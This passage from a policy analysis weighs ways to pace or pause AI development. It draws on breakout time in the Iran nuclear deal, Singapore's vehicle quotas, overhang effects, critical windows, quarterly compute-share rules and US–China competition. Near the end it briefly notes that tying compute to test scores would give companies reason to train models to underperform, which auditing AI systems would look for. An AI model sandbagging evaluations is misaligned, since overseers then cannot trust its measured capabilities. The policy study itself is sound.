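| January 2019, with Iran fully complying | about 12 months |
| June 2020, after Iran had exceeded several limits | 3–6 months |
| Year 13 of the deal, if it had continued | 4 months |

The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated the last figure after seeing Iran's confidential plan to install better centrifuges once the early limits expired. By this estimate, those centrifuges would have undone most of the deal's gain even if Iran had kept every promise.

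The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in May 2019. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors still can't verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which they should normally check every month. They have also never visited an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing, and don't know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without this information, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with much confidence.

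Even a good estimate of breakout time covers only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon, which former American officials thought might take another year. It also doesn't measure intent. By mid-2020 Iran's breakout time had fallen by at least half, but the State Department saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Finally, the estimate assumes that Iran would use its known plants. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, so the deal also gave inspectors access to undeclared sites.

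A proposal from September 2026 would define an AI pause in the same way. Governments would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to dangerous systems, such as AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help create a deadly new virus. The long period leaves room for error in the estimate. If three years turned out to be one, governments could still react, but if they had planned for only one year, they might have just four months.

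Suppose danger begins 30 points above the best permitted model on a capability index, and a rogue team with the permitted number of chips could gain 10 points a year. Breakout would take three years. If somebody leaked a method that raised the team's pace to 15 points a year, breakout would take two. The regulator could restore the third year by cutting the permitted number of chips until the pace fell back to 10 points a year, or by lowering the permitted capability level by 15 points. A smaller reduction in the capability level might be enough, since a weaker model would also help the team less with its research.

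Breakout time has an advantage over a capability ceiling as a control variable because it can account for a model that is harmless in itself but would let someone build a harmful one before anybody notices. It also accounts for the combined effect of chips, methods and existing models. But it is a forecast, and a regulator would still have to enforce it through limits on each of those things.

That forecast would be much harder for AI than for uranium. Enrichment follows known physics, and the United States reportedly ran its own IR-1 centrifuges to test its assumptions. A government could run a similar test for AI by giving a team the permitted chips and models and seeing how fast it progressed, but finishing the test would mean building the dangerous system. Past progress is also harder to undo. Iran could dilute its uranium under inspection, whereas the proposal might require companies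 to destroy the weights of their best current models, and an inspector could never be sure that no copy survived.

### A growth rate for cars

Singapore's Land Transport Authority sets how fast the number of vehicles may grow each year, then auctions permits to own a vehicle for ten years. In February 2018 it cut the growth rate for cars and motorcycles from 0.25% to zero. It cited a shortage of land, with roads already covering 12% of the country (The Edge Singapore's *Singapore will stop increasing car numbers February 2018* (2017)). The rate will stay at zero until at least the end of January 2028.

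The state can easily count vehicles because it registers every one, and it can refuse to register any without a permit. But holding the total steady doesn't keep sales of new cars steady. At zero growth, someone can buy a new car only when another owner gives one up, so a good year for sales leads to a surge of permits about ten years later. CarBuyer's *New annual vehicle growth rate for Singapore in 2018* calculated that the cut to zero removed only 66 of 3,360 monthly permits in one category of car and 59 of 2,748 in another. A zero-growth limit on AI chips would likewise let companies replace old chips with faster ones.

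The quota also doesn't limit driving. A car needs one permit whether it covers 3,000 or 30,000 kilometres a year, and an owner who has paid a high price at auction has some reason to make full use of the car. Singapore therefore charges separately for using busy roads. Total distance driven fell by about 6% from 2019 to 2023, but LTA's *Injection of Additional COE Quota with Reduced Usage & ERP 2.0 Transition* (2024) attributes the fall partly to more flexible working since the pandemic, so the quota can't account for much of it.

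The authority responded by adding up to 20,000 permits over several years from February 2025, although the official growth rate remained zero. It argued that people were driving less and that a new satellite-based charging system would let it control congestion more directly, perhaps by charging for each kilometre driven. It had made a similar exception between 1997 and 2003, adding 10,500 permits after it introduced electronic road charges. The limit on the number of cars was a proxy for limiting traffic, and the authority loosened it as it became better able to manage traffic directly.

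For AI, the number of chips or users corresponds to the number of cars, and the amount of inference to the distance driven. Singapore has advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It is a small island with one government, and people can't drive there in a car parked abroad, though they can use a model that runs abroad. Congestion also builds up gradually, so if the authority issues too many permits it can issue fewer later, whereas an AI regulator may be unable to correct the mistake of allowing one dangerous model.

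### Improvements the rules don't count

The limits that outsiders could check mostly held, at least for a time. Soviet tests appear to have stayed within 150 kilotons, Iran was complying fully in January 2019, and Singapore has an accurate count of its cars. Limits became less effective as things they didn't cover improved, such as sonar, cruisers and missile accuracy. Central banks had a similar problem when new kinds of bank account changed what their money targets measured. How long a limit remained useful depended largely on how quickly the things it didn't cover improved. This is discouraging for a cap on training compute alone, because training methods improve faster than any of these did.

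The Iran deal resisted this better than most while it was in force, because it restricted the quality of centrifuges as well as their number. Iran's newer IR-8 had a claimed output of 24 units, while the head of its atomic agency put the IR-1's output at less than 2 in practice. A limit of 5,060 centrifuges of any design would therefore have done very little to restrict Iran's enrichment capacity.

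Dutch herring fishing is a much older and stronger exception to the pattern. Hoyle cites a study that found almost no technological innovation in the fishery for more than 300 years, from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, because the law prevented it. Creep is therefore not inevitable when a government is willing to forbid better methods and can enforce the ban. The example doesn't show that the herring were better off, however, and technology was changing more slowly in most fields at the time. Officials could also see a new kind of net by looking at the boat, whereas a better way to train a model may be a few lines of code. Enforcing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would restrict research into training methods, would require finding that code.

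## Unused progress and combinations of limits

Improvements that a rule doesn't cover can weaken it while it is in force and cause a burst of progress when it ends. An overhang is progress that a limit only delays, so companies can release it quickly later.

### When the end of a limit brings a jump

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause unusually fast progress later. First, the limit has to end suddenly, or companies have to find a way around it. Second, progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit. A limit that rises gradually doesn't meet the first condition, and neither does a permanent limit that nobody can evade.

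The second condition is harder to judge. Suppose the best model scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier is rising by 20 points a year, and governments pause progress for one year. Six months after the pause ends, the best model will score 184 if progress has resumed at its old rate, or 204 if companies have fully caught up. In the second case, they will have made eighteen months of progress in six.

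AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between these two cases. Chips and training methods keep improving during a pause, which helps companies catch up. But companies learn from each large training run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. A paused company may also have less revenue, investment and user data, and may find it harder to keep its researchers.

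An overhang causes trouble even before the limit ends. felipecalerof points out that better chips and methods make the forbidden level of capability cheaper to reach, so more companies and countries can reach it, and each would gain more by breaking the rule. He also gives two reasons why an overhang might grow more slowly over several years, though he isn't confident about either. Lower demand for chips would slow their improvement, and AI progress might approach natural limits, after which little would be left to release.

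### Stored algorithms, chips and models

Almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, according to Larsen and colleagues, but different limits store different things.

| Limit | What builds up | What happens if the limit suddenly ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on log-perplexity | Better training methods | The next training run uses all of them at once |
| Cap on research compute | Chips doing other work | Companies move the chips back to research |
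| Deployment lag | Capable models that researchers may not use | Researchers get the newest model the same day |

The stored training methods could produce the largest jump. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and companies couldn't use the gains for two years, their next run would get nine times as much from the same number of operations. The methods could also leak to companies or countries outside the agreement. This is why Larsen and colleagues would support a perplexity cap much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining.

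A cap on research compute leaves fewer finished advances waiting for use. In the earlier example of a 15% cap, with total compute tripling each year, research after two years runs at 138% of its original speed, compared with 269% without the cap. If the cap ended then, research would speed up to that same 269%, but with fewer advances made so far. It might go somewhat faster than that for a while, because researchers wouldn't yet have used up the easier ideas.

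A lag leaves finished models unused, and a thief could use them immediately. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI's contribution to researchers' productivity doubled every six months, ending a nine-month lag would speed up research by nearly 80% in one day.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that a policy can reduce one overhang only by increasing the others. This is a useful warning about limits on a single variable, but a policy could in principle hold back methods, chips and models together. That would mean restricting academic research and chip factories as well as AI companies, which felipecalerof thinks would be very costly.

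A delay can be worthwhile even if it creates an overhang. Larsen and colleagues reply that such a delay does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained earlier, and that governments may keep the limit or lift it gradually. Whether the delay helps overall depends on what people can do with time at different levels of capability.

### Critical windows

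felipecalerof calls a range of capability a critical window if preparation is most useful there and the models aren't yet seriously dangerous. For misalignment, the window might open when models are close enough to the dangerous ones for experiments to be informative, and capable enough to help with the research. For unemployment, it might open when the first job losses make voters and politicians willing to act.

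In the table, the window runs from 184 to 204 on the index. The frontier starts at 174 and, without a limit, would rise by 20 points a year.

| Policy | Reaches 184 | Reaches 204 | Time in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| One-year pause now, then the old rate | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| One-year pause now, then full catch-up in six months | Month 14 | Month 18 | 4 months |
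| Limit of 10 points a year, starting at 184 | Month 6 | Month 30 | 24 months |

The early pause never lengthens the time in the window, and with full catch-up it cuts that time by two-thirds. The growth limit doubles the time in the window. If chips and methods have kept improving at their usual rate, the growth limit has also built up an overhang of about 20 points by month 30, so dropping the limit suddenly then would be dangerous.

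Nobody knows where such a window begins, and people may not recognise it when they are in it, so felipecalerof prefers limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen. He would accept a full pause in some cases, for example if harm would come very abruptly or if the necessary preparation would take too long for slower progress to provide enough time. He also warns that extra time in the window can do net harm if people waste it, because thieves have longer to steal models that are already quite capable.

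### Where different limits gain time

A regulator who wants time at high levels of capability might choose a different limit from one who wants time soon. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to compare two of its proposals, the nine-month lag and the set of minimum compute shares that leaves 5% for capabilities, starting when AI can fully automate coding. The fixed shares gained most of their time at relatively low levels of capability, while the lag slowed progress more at higher levels.

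A simpler calculation suggests why. Divide future progress into four stages, in each of which AI's contribution to researchers' productivity doubles, and suppose that at full speed these stages would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A research cap that halves speed makes each stage take twice as long. Under a nine-month lag, researchers use a model that is 9/L doublings behind the newest, where L is the actual length of the stage in months. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, and F as the length at full speed:

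L = F × 2^(0.55 × 9 / L)

| Length at full speed | Extra time from the cap | Extra time from the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 3.1 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.6 months |
| 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 2.2 months |

The cap adds time in proportion to the length of the stage, so it adds most when progress is still slow. The lag adds two to three months to every stage, which makes the first stage about a quarter longer and the last one two and a half times as long. But the cap adds about twice as much time in total, and in the last stage the lag adds less than a month more than the cap does. The calculation leaves out that a cap slows research more as AI systems take over the work, because they need chips themselves.

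The AI Futures Project, which values the later time more highly, is confident that strict pacing should start by the time AI fully automates coding. Starting earlier mostly lengthens the period before that milestone. However, if a government plans to wait, companies may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that this one has arrived.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet, and *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes two of them. The model assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year whatever happens to AI progress, so it leaves out any fall in investment that a limit might cause. It also assumes that AI's research taste, its judgement about which research is worth doing, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

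ronbodkin built a variant in which one part of research taste, judging whether a measured improvement has real value, improves by only half a standard deviation. This moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is larger than the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15% research cap. An earlier revision had an even bigger effect. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model (2025)* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

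The general shape probably depends less on exact dates, but it requires progress to accelerate. If every stage took twelve months, the lag would never gain more time than the cap.

### Three layered designs

Each limit misses something, so several proposals combine limits. These proposals differ in what the regulator would set (the instrument), monitor (the target) and ultimately try to achieve (the goal).

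| Design | Instrument | Target | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| felipecalerof | Caps and taxes on research compute, a cap on each training run, and a tax on deployment | Growth in capability, and the speed of job displacement | More useful time in critical windows |
| Leicht | Limits on inputs, and safety standards | How much progress occurs in each period | Institutions and defenders that can keep up |
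| AI Futures Project | Minimum compute shares or a lag | Measured capability, and later assessed risk | A low risk of permanent loss of human control |

felipecalerof would back up his cap and progressive tax on research compute with a cap on individual training runs. This stops a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous model. It also helps against cheating, since a company would find it harder to disguise one huge run as customer traffic than to disguise many small experiments. A company with an approved safety case would get a higher research cap, so it could earn more compute through safety work.

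The regulator would adjust these limits using capability tests, how fast scores grow, unemployment data and measures of how much AI helps researchers. Because government decisions may be too slow, felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers, or a preset schedule that applies unless officials override it. He doesn't give numbers for any of these, so a government would still have to decide how sensitive the limits should be.

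Of the input limits, safety gates and speed limits in Leicht's sequence, the speed limit is the most natural target, and a regulator could use input limits to meet it. A safety gate fits less neatly, because it can stop a company that is within its speed limit or do nothing about one that is far over it. Leicht worries that politicians who become alarmed before anyone has prepared a good design will choose a blunt measure, such as closing a laboratory or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers.

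That last measure is nearly the same as the AI Futures Project's first option, which would enforce a temporary pause by setting the minimum share for customers at 100%. Either the compute minimums or the nine-month lag would come next, followed by the ceiling on assessed risk. Each step should be better than the last if a government does it well, but is also harder to do well. The August proposals recommend choosing only one of the two middle options, but by November elifland and romeo thought combining a research cap with a lag would be best if politics allowed.

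The project's larger, international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), recommends a deal among the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would build more capable systems slowly, over perhaps a decade instead of about a year. The kinds of limit are broadly the same as in the American proposals, and differ mainly because of the length of the deal and the lack of trust between the parties.

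A long agreement could leave a huge number of chips in uses other than capability research. The AI Futures Project calls these chips "dry tinder" because companies could turn them all to research at once if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore includes what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction, which, as the name implies, would leave neither side with its chips for a race. Plan A would also make all AI research public, so violations would be easier to find and companies would have less reason to look for better methods, since rivals would get them too.

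Plan A puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation. A few weeks later, the project suggested that starting with domestic regulation might work better. The US government can act without another country's consent, and the experience could help it design an international agreement.

### Cutting the research share every quarter

Layers need a rule for adjusting them. The AI Futures Project would use capability measurements to adjust the compute shares, but doesn't give a formula. One possible rule has a regulator measure capability every quarter and cut the research share whenever growth exceeds a target:

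new share = old share × (target growth ÷ measured growth)^(1/0.45)

The exponent comes from Greenblatt's formula for research speed. If growth is twice the target, the regulator has to cut the share by 79%.

In the example below, the target is 2 points a quarter, and a research share of 14% meets it exactly. AI then makes researchers more productive, so the same share produces 50% more growth each quarter than in the quarter before.

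| Quarter | Research share under the rule | Growth under the rule | Growth if the share stays at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 5.7% | 3 points | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 2.3% | 3 points | 6.8 points |
| 4 | 0.9% | 3 points | 10.1 points |
| Whole year | | 12 points | 24.4 points |

The rule prevents about half of the growth that a fixed share would have allowed, but growth is still 50% above the annual target of 8 points. Each cut corrects for the previous quarter, but by then research has sped up again. If research doubled in speed between measurements, growth would always be twice the target. Leicht has a similar worry about oversight through regular reports, since much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

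The regulator could reduce the excess by subtracting each quarter's excess growth from the next quarter's target. Growth in the first quarter is one point over, so the target for the second would be only one point. This would bring the year's total down to 8.6 points, but the research share would have to fall to 1.2% as early as the second quarter.

Shares that small would be hard to enforce. Larsen and Dean think auditors could keep their error to about 6%, which is more than the whole share from the second quarter onwards. If AI systems did all the research, research speed would be proportional to compute, and the share would have to fall only to about 4% by the fourth quarter. That is still less than the auditors' error.

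Measuring progress every month would reduce the year's growth under the basic rule to about 9.2 points, if anyone could do it accurately. But the monthly target would be less than one point, and the uncertainty in a single model's score can be several points, so the regulator would often react to noise. The compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would arrive sooner, every two weeks, but a company's research can speed up without any change in its compute.

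A regulator could instead act on a forecast. If it expected the 50% acceleration and cut the share to 5.7% before the first quarter, growth would be exactly 2 points. If the acceleration never came, growth would be 1.3 points, so the false alarm would lose two-thirds of a point of progress. Whether that loss is worth risking depends on how close the frontier is to something dangerous.

Tying compute to scores also gives companies a reason to make their models underperform, so the AI Futures Project would have AI systems search a company's research records for signs that it had trained models to do badly.

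Some parts of a layered policy may not need frequent adjustment. In Gan's model, there is little downside to committing to a constant share for safety research before anyone knows how well the research will work, unless it also advances capabilities.

### One company, one country or several

A limit on one company lets others catch up. If the leader scores 174 and may gain only 8 points a year, a rival at 164 that gains 20 will catch up in ten months. Even a rule that covers everyone can have this effect. felipecalerof notes that an absolute cap on research compute would affect only the leading companies, since smaller ones don't use enough to reach it. Companies across the field would also keep progressing, because they learn from published research and from each other.

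AI Impacts observes that whether progress catches up after a pause determines both the size of the overhang and whether the pause uses up the leader's lead. If progress catches up quickly, the leader can recover its position, but the burst may be dangerous. If progress only resumes at the old rate, there is no burst, but the leader has lost a year. The two common objections to a pause, that it creates an overhang and that it gives away the lead, therefore can't both apply at full strength.

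The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped AI development completely. That is longer than the current American lead in capability, because Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy. The United States could therefore gain about a year by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

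Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei rejects a pause, and seems to Lifland to believe that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

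In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) makes a more optimistic case for acting alone. He argues that the important American advantage lies more in compute, where he estimates a lead of about nine to one, than in models that are a few months better. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, or about six to one. It also explained that a country short of total compute can try fewer approaches and deploy AI less widely, even if it can still train a frontier model.

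Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its research compute, or use enough to stay ahead and devote the rest to safety and security. If China had one unit of compute, American companies together had nine, and each side used half a unit for research, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China.

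He adds two reasons why the downsides of pacing might be smaller than they seem. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the models, so time spent on security could preserve more of the lead than faster research would.

The American compute advantage is large enough for some limits but perhaps not for the strictest. Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% would leave an American company with 23% of its previous research compute. If its Chinese rival kept a 66% share, the American company would have about 80% as much research compute as the rival and, by Parrack's ratio, would progress about 11% more slowly. It could accept this for a while because it started ahead, but not indefinitely.

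The main objection, which Parrack himself raises, is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If the leading Chinese company had a third of the country's compute and the government gave it the rest, the American company's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to less than 1.2 times. Almost any limit on research would then put the American company behind. The American government could pool compute too, but it would have to persuade or compel several rival companies to cooperate.

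The compute lead also depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes two possible directions for those controls, robust enforcement or a more transactional approach to China, with something in between more likely. A government that relied on the compute lead while selling China more chips would undermine its own policy.

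The same lead may make an international agreement harder. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. A rule that held both countries to the same research share would preserve the American advantage in chips, so China would probably prefer equal absolute limits. Under equal absolute limits, the United States would give up most of its research advantage but could keep its deployment advantage.
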